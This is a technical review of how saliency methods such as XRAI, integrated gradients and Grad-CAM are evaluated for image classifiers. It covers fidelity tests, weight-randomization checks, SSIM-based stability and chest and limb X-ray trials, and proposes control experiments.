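A control experiment could separate the effect of XRAI's segments from that of its attributions by keeping the segments and replacing the IG attributions with random scores or the output of the edge detector. The random and edge rankings in the 2019 table don't provide this control because they restore separate pixels. In the random version, each segment would need a single random score, since averaging random pixel scores would give the smallest segments the most extreme averages and put them at the top. On ResNet-50, random pixels had a SIC of 0.445 and XRAI had 0.749. If randomly ranked segments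 scored 0.70, most of that difference would come from the shape of the restored areas. If they scored 0.45, it would come from the attributions.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closest to this control in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They take the scores from gradient-based maps, including IG, and average them over different groupings of pixels, whereas the control needs different scores averaged over the same groups. They describe the effect on fidelity as a reasonable trade-off for more stable maps, which suggests that averaging doesn't automatically improve fidelity.

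The Guided IG paper provides a partial substitute, a test in which Kapishnikov and colleagues ran XRAI with two kinds of attribution. The table gives the SIC scores, with black and white baselines for the methods that need them. The version of Guided IG shown has 40 anchors, which are points where its path must return to the straight line.

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
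|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.537 |
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Adding segments to IG raised the SIC by 0.149 to 0.269. Switching from IG to Guided IG raised it by 0.040 to 0.052 without segments, and by only 0.016 to 0.023 with them. Adding segments therefore raised the score much more than improving the attributions did. We would expect this if the shape of the restored areas accounts for much of XRAI's lead, but it isn't proof. Averaging over segments may have removed the same noise that Guided IG removes, and both sets of attributions, unlike random scores, contain real information about the network.

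Grad-CAM again beat ordinary XRAI on all three ImageNet networks, narrowly on two of them. On Open Images, another large collection of photographs, Grad-CAM scored below even IG, possibly because it tends to highlight the space between objects when a picture contains several, as Kapishnikov and colleagues noticed in 2019. The same group at Google developed XRAI, Guided IG and the SIC, so an independent replication would be useful.

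Another experiment in the Guided IG paper avoids the question of dots and patches. It computes attributions along a closed loop from a photograph through two random images and back. Reversing a loop flips the sign of its attributions, so the average over all loops is zero for every pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues treat any deviation from zero as error. Over 10,000 loops on Inception, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of IG's. This supports the claim that the straight path picks up noise, but it doesn't show whether changing the path or averaging within segments is the better remedy.

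### Smoothing without segments

If adding up attributions helps, it may not require segments. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, blurred finished IG maps, replacing each pixel's attribution with a weighted average of those around it. They tested the maps on grids of four photographs, usually from four different classes, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map would score 0.25.

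On VGG-11, IG with the widest blur beat Grad-CAM, and the correlation between the two methods' scores across individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The blur helped IG similarly on ResNet-18. A simple blur can therefore remove much of the difference between a grainy map and a smooth one.

Part of the gain arises because the score counts only positive attributions. Suppose the correct photograph has positive attributions totaling 60 and negative ones totaling −40, and each of the other three has 50 and −50. The score is then $60/210$, or 0.29, barely better than that of a uniform map. If blurring makes the positive and negative values within each photograph cancel, 20 remains on the correct photograph and nothing on the others, so the score rises to a perfect 1 even though each photograph's total is unchanged.

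Blurring also adds up over areas, so this result supports the idea behind XRAI, but not its use of segments in particular, because the blur ignores the edges in the picture. Blurring also doesn't always help pixel methods. It improved gradient times input on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a version of VGG-11 with batch normalization, a common type of layer that recentres the signals inside a network. Rao and colleagues think this recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so adding them up no longer recovers the total.

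The grid score measures localization, but a network might legitimately use something in a neighbouring photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which each photograph goes through the network separately and has its own output. The other three can't affect that output, so any attribution on them is wrong. IG did almost perfectly because the gradients on the other photographs are exactly zero. When two photographs in the grid belonged to the same class, Grad-CAM wrongly marked both, although only one could have influenced the score. They didn't test XRAI, but the average of a segment full of zeros is zero, so it should go wrong only where a widened segment crosses from one photograph into another. This test would probably separate Grad-CAM and XRAI, which score nearly the same on PICs.

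Rao and colleagues also point out that Grad-CAM has an easier task than IG, because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network. When they applied IG at the same late layer, it localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Comparisons between XRAI and Grad-CAM have the same imbalance, because XRAI also attributes the output to the input pixels.

The Guided IG paper directly compares smoothing and segments once, again on localization. With a black baseline, IG with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the photograph, beat XRAI on all three ImageNet networks and on Open Images. The margins were small, such as 0.773 to 0.765 on Inception. Adding a white baseline, as XRAI normally does, raised its Inception score to 0.820. Kapishnikov and colleagues don't give a SmoothGrad score with both baselines, so the comparison is incomplete.

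On 165 retina photographs, however, IG scored higher than XRAI. With a black baseline, IG had a localization AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.793 for XRAI and 0.637 for IG with SmoothGrad. Adding the white baseline reduced IG's lead over XRAI to 0.014. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser attributions may suit these images better.

### Removing pixels

Most other fidelity tests count pixels instead of bytes. Sensitivity-n, a property that Ancona and colleagues proposed, can be used as such a test. The test removes many random sets of $n$ pixels and computes the correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting change in the output.

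Removing random sets of pixels is a weak test of regions. If each pixel has a 10% chance of removal, an object of 10,000 pixels loses about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Almost every set removes nearly the same share of every large region, so the correlation depends mostly on finer differences. Averaging over segments raises the score if those differences are noise and lowers it if they are real. Removing random patches would test regions much better.

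In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks using a similar measure, faithfulness correlation. They found that it did little to distinguish the methods.

Insertion and deletion are more common. Insertion restores pixels from the highest-ranked down, usually starting from a blurred image, and a high area under the confidence curve is good. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, usually replacing them with black, and a low area is good. For an image of $d$ pixels, with $p_i$ the network's confidence after $i$ of them, the area is

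$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i.$$

Deletion tends to favour grainy maps, because black dots scattered over an object damage its texture and edges everywhere at once, so the model's confidence falls quickly. In Hartley and colleagues' deletion test, for example, the pixel map beat the segments. Insertion probably favours connected maps, because a restored patch looks like part of a photograph, while restored dots look like noise.

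*EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods that do best on deletion may do worst on insertion, and vice versa. Many researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which combines the two biases without guaranteeing that they cancel.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the objection that a network has never seen images with missing pixels. It trains a new network on images without their top-ranked pixels, as Hartley and colleagues did in the test where segments beat pixels. ROAR probably favours connected maps, since the new network can learn to fill in scattered gaps. The new network may also learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so a map that correctly described the original could still get a poor score.

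ROAD ("remove and debias") does not require retraining. It fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise, so that the shape of the mask is harder to detect. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and a map ranks the 12 and the 16 first. When the program removes those two pixels, averaging their neighbours restores both exactly, so no information is lost. If it instead removes a solid block containing a cat's whisker, the filling erases the whisker. ROAD therefore also tends to favour maps that highlight connected regions, at least where brightness varies smoothly.

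### What replaces the missing pixels

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026), a breast MRI study, shows how much the filling can matter. The study tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and learns how they relate to each other. The methods included Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which traces the transformer's internal links between patches, but not IG or XRAI.

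Replacing patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans gave the class-specific methods deletion scores of 0.346 to 0.358, while a random ranking scored 0.355. The artificial black probably disrupted the network so much that the order of replacement hardly mattered. Using the darkest value in each scan instead made the methods easy to tell apart, with the random ranking scoring 0.476 and Grad-CAM 0.323.

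Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods with every filling. Rollout was slightly ahead with the artificial black, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with white and with the darkest natural value. They tied when the program removed patches from the transformer's calculations. The confidence intervals overlapped each time, so the changes in order may be due to chance. It is more serious that nearly all differences collapsed with the artificial black, because a researcher who used only that filling might conclude that no method was better than guessing.

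The network was right only 57% of the time and the test set had 116 scans, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The advice to try several fillings is still sound. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does this for photographs by averaging insertion and deletion scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillings.

### Results on newer networks

Whether smooth or grainy maps do better also depends on the network. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) compared IG with RISE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. RISE hides the image behind many random smooth masks and credits the areas that were visible when the network was confident, so its maps are smooth. The table shows insertion minus deletion, where higher is better.

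| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| IG | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

RISE won clearly on the two older convolutional networks, and IG on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that starts by dividing the image into patches. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit networks such as ResNet-50 but are a handicap on networks that work with patches. They also cite earlier findings that the pooling steps in convolutional networks add fine-grained noise to gradients.

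The result for ConvNeXt is fragile. The main comparison uses blur for insertion and black for deletion. In a separate comparison of fillings on the same network, RISE beat IG with noise (0.266 to 0.138), black (0.267 to 0.191) and blur (0.198 to 0.160). With RISE, removing 44% of the image was enough to change ConvNeXt's prediction, compared with 53% with IG. The vision transformer result is better evidence for IG, but Møller and colleagues don't report a comparison of fillings for that network.

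Filtering the noise out of the gradients may have raised IG's score on ResNet-50 by only 0.010, from 0.397 to 0.407. Møller and colleagues report a rise from 0.374 to 0.407, but 0.374 is IG's average over all four networks.

Their own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. It succeeds on three of the four networks, so its maps show what scores well on those tests. In several of the published examples, Ra-NEM marks the outline of an object and leaves out much of the inside, such as most of a hammer's head. XRAI instead fills in whole segments. A method designed to do well on insertion and deletion would therefore not necessarily produce maps like XRAI's, even though XRAI does well on PICs.

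All these tests also assume that one ranking can give the best set at every size. Møller and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity, meaning that the best set of $n$ pixels must be part of the best set of $n + 1$. Suppose a dog's nose alone gives a confidence of 0.5, either eye alone gives 0, both eyes together give 1, and the nose with one eye still gives 0.5. The best single region is the nose, but the best pair is the two eyes. No ranking can give both, so every map, whether it ranks pixels or segments, scores below the best possible at some size.

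A search found no XRAI scores on vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark includes IG and several transformers, but not XRAI. They found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, so the 2019 and 2021 results are weak evidence of how XRAI would do on transformers. RISE did poorly on the vision transformer, but XRAI may not, because its segments follow edges while RISE produces round blurs.

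Removing patches inside the transformer, as Poolpol and colleagues did, would be a good way to test whether XRAI's segments rank the patches better than plain squares do. This method needs no filling, and it converts every map to scores for square patches before the test begins. IG would then also be an area-based method, with squares as its areas, and scattered dots could not raise or lower either map's result.

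## Stability and dependence on the trained model

Fidelity tests change the image, but researchers can also test a saliency method by changing the network and using the same image. Replacing the network's weights with random ones should change the saliency map, while retraining the network ideally should not. XRAI's maps tend to change little in either case, so their stability may be a strength or may mean that the network has little influence on them.

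### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight randomization test on an Inception network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random ones block by block, from the output layer back towards the image, and made new maps at each of the 17 stages. In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained small networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

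Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, the source of SWAG's gradients, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

In the IG map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had random weights. The absolute values of the attributions also stayed correlated with those in the original map. But the correlation between the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

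The cause is the factor $x_i - x_i'$ in IG's formula, which puts the image itself into the map. Suppose the baseline is black and two networks have unrelated random average gradients $u_i$ and $v_i$. Their attributions are $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$, which are uncorrelated. Their sizes, $|x_i u_i|$ and $|x_i v_i|$, share the factor $x_i$. If the gradients follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the correlation between the sizes is

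$$r = \frac{(2/\pi)\,c}{c + 1 - 2/\pi},$$

where $c$ is the variance of the brightness divided by its squared mean. For an image with brightness spread evenly from black to white, $r$ is 0.30. For one with 80% black pixels and 20% white ones, roughly like a handwritten digit, it is 0.58. This fits what Adebayo and colleagues saw, since the image showed through most clearly in pictures with an empty background. They warn that an analyst could mistake the IG map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

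XRAI averages signed attributions, so random signs within a segment should largely cancel, and the segment ranking should depend on the model's weights. Kapishnikov and colleagues state that their changes to IG let XRAI pass the visual check that IG had not convincingly passed, but the result was different on chest X-rays.

### The chest X-ray trial

The trial that produced the blurry averaged mask tested XRAI in detail on both kinds of stability. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) published the final version as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two public datasets. One has 10,675 X-rays, some with outlines of a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other has 14,863 X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They tested on about a tenth of each.

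Arun and colleagues compared eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, IG, IG with SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of those last two called Guided Grad-CAM, and XRAI. They judged each by four criteria:

1. Localization, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The comparisons were the averaged mask and a network trained to find the abnormality, which was a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.
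2. Repeatability, the SSIM between maps from two separately trained Inception-v3 networks.
3. Reproducibility, the SSIM between maps from an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121.
4. Sensitivity to the weights, tested by scrambling Inception-v3 block by block.

Repeatability and reproducibility each had two thresholds, a minimum of 0.5 and a higher standard equal to the similarity between the outputs of two separately trained localizers. The table shows how XRAI did on the first three criteria.

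| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localization (AUPRC): XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Localization: averaged mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Localization: trained localizer | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Repeatability (SSIM): XRAI | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Reproducibility (SSIM): XRAI | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Similarity of two trained localizers (SSIM) | 0.976 | 0.802 |

XRAI scored best of the eight methods in every comparison. On both pneumothorax and pneumonia, it was the only method that localized significantly better than the averaged mask, and on pneumonia it was even more repeatable than RetinaNet. SmoothGrad had the worst repeatability, at 0.176 and 0.270.

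However, XRAI's lead over the mask on pneumonia depends on the measure. By the area under the ROC curve, which gives more credit for leaving healthy areas unmarked, XRAI scored 0.890, the mask 0.886 and IG 0.787. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube is a sign of pneumothorax but may lie mostly outside the outline, so a correct map could lose points for marking it.

For the weight test, Arun and colleagues set each method's threshold to the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of its maps from the trained network. A method passes if its "scrambled" score in the table is below its threshold, which means that scrambling all the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another X-ray would.

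| Method | Pneumothorax, scrambled | Pneumothorax, threshold | Pneumonia, scrambled | Pneumonia, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| IG | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Plain gradients | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
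| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

XRAI and IG were the only methods to fail on both datasets. XRAI missed its threshold by 0.183 and 0.077, and IG by 0.067 and 0.018. XRAI's large margins make its failure harder to dismiss than some of the other verdicts, which are too close to mean much. On pneumothorax, for example, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and plain gradients failed by 0.011. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, although Adebayo and colleagues use it as their main example of failure. It fell below its threshold only after the last block of weights was randomized. A pass here is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

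### Failing the test and still depending on training

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps from the scrambled networks localized abnormalities. XRAI did significantly better with trained weights than with random ones on both the pneumothorax and pneumonia datasets. IG did better with trained weights on pneumothorax, but its results on pneumonia did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). So although XRAI failed the test of dependence on the weights, its maps contained information that could only have come from training.

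Both results can be true because SSIM covers the whole map, while AUPRC depends mostly on the highest-ranked areas. Suppose an X-ray has 100 segments of equal size and the lesion fills two of them. A scrambled network ranks these two 50th and 51st, while a trained network ranks them first and second and keeps the others in the same order. The other 98 segments move by at most two places, so the maps look almost identical and the SSIM is high, but the AUPRC rises from about 0.03 to 1.

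The real differences were surely smaller than this, since a significance test on hundreds of X-rays can detect a slight improvement. An earlier paper on the same pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), measured overlap with the boxes by the Dice score, which counts only the area that a map marks. XRAI's score fell little when the model was given random weights or retrained on randomly flipped labels, whereas Grad-CAM's fell substantially in both cases.

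IG on pneumonia shows the opposite combination. Scrambling the weights changed the map a great deal (SSIM 0.230) but didn't make it worse at locating pneumonia. This is probably because pneumonia appears as a white patch in the dark lung, and IG with a black baseline tends to give bright pixels large attributions whatever the weights. A pneumothorax is dark, so brightness alone wouldn't help locate it, and training did improve IG's localization there.

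### What SSIM rewards

XRAI's high repeatability could come from the networks, which would be encouraging. It could also come from the segmentation, which depends only on the image and so is identical for every network, or from SSIM, which gives smooth maps higher scores.

SSIM compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results. In each window it computes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2},$$

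where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the maps. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and for maps with values from 0 to 1 they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009.

An XRAI map is flat within any window that lies inside a single segment, so the variances and the covariance are zero and the right-hand fraction equals 1. If the segment scores 0.4 under one network and 0.8 under another, the left-hand fraction is $0.64/0.80$ and the SSIM is 0.80, even though one score is twice the other. For two speckled maps with the same mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.2 but uncorrelated speckles, the left-hand fraction is 1 and the right-hand one is $0.0009/0.0809$, so the SSIM is 0.01.

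Patchy maps can get a high SSIM even if their scores are pure chance. If each map gives the segment an independent random score, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected SSIM inside it (ignoring $c_1$) is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}\, da\, db = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Shared outlines raise the score further. In windows that contain an edge, the SSIM of unrelated maps averages close to zero. If outlines cross 20% of the windows in each map, two maps with the same outlines are both flat in 80% of the windows, and their expected SSIM is about 0.55. With unrelated outlines, both maps are flat in only 64% of the windows, and the expected SSIM is about 0.44. In this simple model, smoothness accounts for more of the similarity than the shared segments do. The numbers are only rough, because the scores in real XRAI maps aren't evenly spread.

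The thresholds in the weight test help to interpret the chest X-ray results. Each is the average SSIM between one network's maps of different X-rays. They are 0.631 and 0.646 for XRAI, and 0.239 and 0.212 for IG. XRAI can therefore easily meet a minimum of 0.5 for repeatability, since even its maps of different patients average well above that. The same minimum is much harder for IG to meet.

On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.643, compared with 0.631 for maps of different X-rays from one network. If single pairs vary by about 0.1, an average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the difference could be chance. The reproducibility of 0.487 was lower than either. XRAI's map also resembled the map from the scrambled network (0.814) more than the map from a second trained one, but the reverse should be true if its stability came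 from learning. Both trained networks also began from the same ImageNet weights, apparently with only a new final layer, which should have made their maps more alike.

The pneumonia results are better for XRAI. Maps from two trained networks had an agreement score of 0.836, well above the 0.646 for different X-rays and the 0.723 for the scrambled network. At least part of that agreement seems to come from what the networks learned.

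Rank correlation avoids the bias towards smooth maps, because two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of zero however smooth the maps are. Arun and colleagues (2020) used it on pneumonia X-rays and found that Grad-CAM, not XRAI, gave the most similar maps across architectures. So XRAI's lead in reproducibility may depend on using SSIM to measure similarity.

But XRAI's maps were also slow to change under randomization in the 2020 paper, so SSIM can't be the full explanation. The images may have influenced the ranking of segments as well as their outlines. XRAI's two baselines make a pixel's attribution depend on its brightness, so if a random network has similar average gradients all over the image, XRAI will rank segments roughly by brightness, in either direction. Chest X-rays have large areas of even brightness, so this could make maps look alike without any learning, though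 nobody seems to have tested it.

A good saliency map should sometimes change when a network is retrained, because equally accurate networks may rely on different features. For example, one may identify a wolf by the animal itself and another by the snow around it. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma in photographs of the retina, compared maps from networks with the same architecture across five training runs. For seven methods on VGG-19 and Inception-v3, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25. These low correlations could come from noisy maps or from differences between the networks, and a stability score can't be used to determine which.

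### Upper-limb X-rays

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the same four criteria to X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024). They tested six methods, leaving out guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM. Three radiologists drew boxes around fractures, metal implants, arthritis and other abnormalities.

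Intersection over union (IoU) measures repeatability and reproducibility here. It is the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in at least one. The table lists the best and worst methods and the radiologists' average.

| Criterion | Best method | Worst method | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (AUPRC) | XRAI, 0.590 | SmoothGrad, 0.438 | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (IoU) | IG, 0.551 | SmoothGrad, 0.427 | 0.613 |
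| Reproducibility (IoU) | XRAI, 0.502 | SmoothGrad, 0.250 | 0.613 |

IG had the highest repeatability, at 0.551, meaning it gave the most similar maps for two networks of the same architecture. XRAI led on localization and on agreement between architectures. IG's lead on repeatability would be expected if SSIM had inflated XRAI's score in the chest trial, but the studies also used different images and networks, so the change of measure may not be the reason. IG was only 0.062 behind the radiologists on repeatability, while XRAI was 0.226 behind them on localization.

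The weight test produced conflicting results at different stages of the project. In *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 conference abstract, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues reported that only plain gradients, IG and IG with SmoothGrad passed. In the 2024 abstract, every method passed except IG with SmoothGrad. IG and plain gradients passed both times, but the other four results reversed, as XRAI, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad went from fail to pass and IG with SmoothGrad went from pass to fail.

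Neither abstract explains the reversals, but the two report different measures. According to its abstract, the 2022 study measured localization by the area under the ROC curve and followed Arun and colleagues' framework, which uses SSIM for the weight test. The 2024 abstract reports AUPRC and IoU.

If the weight test also moved from SSIM to IoU, that could explain why XRAI now passes. In the example with 100 segments, suppose each map marks its top ten. When the two lesion segments move to the top, they push two others out of the ten, so the maps share eight of twelve marked segments and the IoU is 0.67, although their SSIM is still high. But this is a guess, and a new threshold or newly trained networks could have had the same effect. I wouldn't count XRAI's pass as evidence against its failure on chest X-rays without knowing which change was responsible.

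### Separating the network from the segments

A control experiment could show how much of XRAI's stability comes from the networks. It would use one set of X-rays and several trained networks, and measure similarity in four conditions:

1. Ordinary XRAI maps from two trained networks.
2. The same segments, but with a random score for each segment, drawn separately for the two maps.
3. Random scores again, but with one of the maps using segments borrowed from another patient's X-ray.
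4. Ordinary XRAI maps from a trained network and a scrambled one.

The similarity in condition 3 comes from smoothness alone. The increase from condition 3 to condition 2 comes from sharing segments. The increase from condition 2 to condition 4 shows how much the image and the architecture determine the ranking without training, for example through brightness. Only the increase from condition 4 to condition 1 is agreement that the networks learned. In the published figures, this last difference is about 0.11 for pneumonia and negative for pneumothorax.

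The experiment should measure rank correlation as well as SSIM, and should include IG maps blurred to match the smoothness of XRAI's. If the blurred IG maps were just as stable, there would be no reason to attribute XRAI's stability to its segments.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) has a useful way to report such results. It places each correlation on a scale between a floor, which is the similarity to the map of a different animal with the same disease, and a ceiling, which is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers. The study didn't test XRAI, but one can make a crude version of the scale from the chest X-ray trial, with maps of different X-rays as the floor and identical maps as the ceiling. On that scale, XRAI's raw repeatability score of 0.836 for pneumonia is 54% of the way up, and its score of 0.643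 for pneumothorax is only 3% of the way up.

### Small changes to the image

A saliency map can also change greatly when the network stays the same and the image changes only slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) was the first paper to show this, according to Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. Dombrowski and colleagues later showed that an attacker can make the map match any chosen picture without changing the prediction.

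Repetto and colleagues tested ten methods, but not XRAI, on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Eight were for convolutional networks: IG, DeepLIFT, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM. The other two, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, were for vision transformers.

Their attack finds the pixels with the highest attributions, then adjusts the image in up to 100 small steps to lower those attributions while penalizing any change in the prediction. Each colour value can change by at most 2 on a scale of 255, so the altered image looks the same to a person. For natural noise, the researchers lowered the contrast, compressed the image as a JPEG or added speckle. The table shows the SSIM between the maps before and after each change, for a ResNet-50 on skin photographs.

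| Change to the image | Network's accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Attack on the map | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++, whose maps are smooth, did better than SmoothGrad against natural noise but worse against the attack. Plain gradients scored only 0.29 under attack. Repetto and colleagues judge SmoothGrad the most robust method overall across the convolutional networks and datasets. IG was not among the four most robust methods against either the noise or the attack.

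Some of the instability under natural noise may be correct. The network's accuracy was 0.91 on clean images, but JPEG compression and speckle changed many of its predictions, and the saliency maps should change with them. The attack and the lower contrast are fairer tests of stability because accuracy hardly changed under either.

The results for Grad-CAM++ are only a partial guide to how XRAI might perform. Averaging attributions over a segment should help against speckle, but not against an attack that pushes all the attributions in a segment in the same direction. An attacker who knew the segments could target their averages directly.

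Unlike Grad-CAM++, XRAI also has the weakness that its segments can change when the image is corrupted. Lower contrast shrinks the colour differences that separate neighbouring segments, and compression can create false edges. Because the segments don't depend on the network, segmentation may make XRAI's maps more stable across networks but less stable across noisy copies of one X-ray. Running Repetto and colleagues' tests on XRAI, once with new segments for each corrupted image and once with the original segments, would measure how much re-segmentation affects stability.

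A saliency map can also be too stable. If it stays the same when the model's performance drops, a doctor can't use it to detect the problem. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

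## Which images and purposes suit each method

Google sells access to both integrated gradients (IG) and XRAI. According to Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, XRAI works best on natural, high-contrast photographs with several objects, and IG is ideal for non-natural images such as X-rays. The page also states that XRAI works poorly on low-contrast images that are all one shade, such as X-rays; very wide or tall images, such as panoramas; and very large images. It cites no experiments, and its advice on X-rays conflicts with trials in which XRAI located abnormalities better than any other saliency method.

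### Contrast, shape and size

The way XRAI draws its segments suggests why contrast matters. Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as a separate group. It merges two neighbouring groups $C_1$ and $C_2$ if

$$w \le \min\Big(\mathrm{Int}(C_1) + \frac{k}{|C_1|},\ \mathrm{Int}(C_2) + \frac{k}{|C_2|}\Big).$$

Here $w$ is the smallest colour difference between adjacent pixels on opposite sides of the border, $\mathrm{Int}(C)$ measures the contrast inside a group $C$, $|C|$ is the group's size and $k$ is the scale setting. A border therefore remains only if $w$ is greater than the contrast inside at least one of the groups.

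Brightness might jump by 60 levels out of 255 from one pixel to the next at the edge of a goldfinch's wing, but take 20 pixels to change that much at the fuzzy edge of a patch of pneumonia, or 3 levels per pixel. If neighbouring pixels inside the lung also differ by 3 levels, the segmentation algorithm can merge the pneumonia with healthy lung, and XRAI then averages the attributions of both. IG avoids this problem because it doesn't look for edges. However, it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so Google Cloud overstates the case in saying that IG highlights important areas regardless of contrast.

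XRAI suits pictures with several objects because it can pick segments anywhere in the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that in a photograph of a spaniel, XRAI selects both eyes and the snout separately, while Grad-CAM starts at one eye and grows outwards. IG is weaker in crowded pictures partly because of how its results are displayed. Google Cloud's default output outlines areas with high positive attributions but doesn't rank them, and one outline may span several objects, so a viewer can't tell which of three dogs mattered most.

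Panoramas are probably a problem because many networks accept only a fixed, usually square, input. *SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) notes that resizing changes an image's resolution and proportions and may lead to poor maps. Resizing a panorama from 3,000 by 500 pixels to 299 by 299 turns a person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall into a strip 4 wide and 60 tall. This harms IG too, because the network receives the same distorted image. XRAI then widens the strip's segment by 5 pixels on every side, so about three quarters of the widened segment is background.

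XRAI is slow on very large images because it rescores every remaining segment in each round, computing up to $S(S+1)/2$ scores for $S$ segments. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and roughly quadruples the number of segments, so XRAI computes about 16 times as many scores. If the program also scans the whole image for each score, the selection takes about 64 times as long. One IG step in a convolutional network needs only about four times as much computation.

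### Why XRAI can do well on X-rays

In the trial by Arun and colleagues, XRAI was the best of eight methods at locating pneumonia and pneumothorax. Venkatesh and colleagues found it the best of six on X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands. One reason may be that these X-rays have areas of contrasting brightness, such as the dark lungs next to the bright heart and ribs in a chest X-ray. XRAI's segments may therefore follow the anatomy even when they miss the edge of the lesion.

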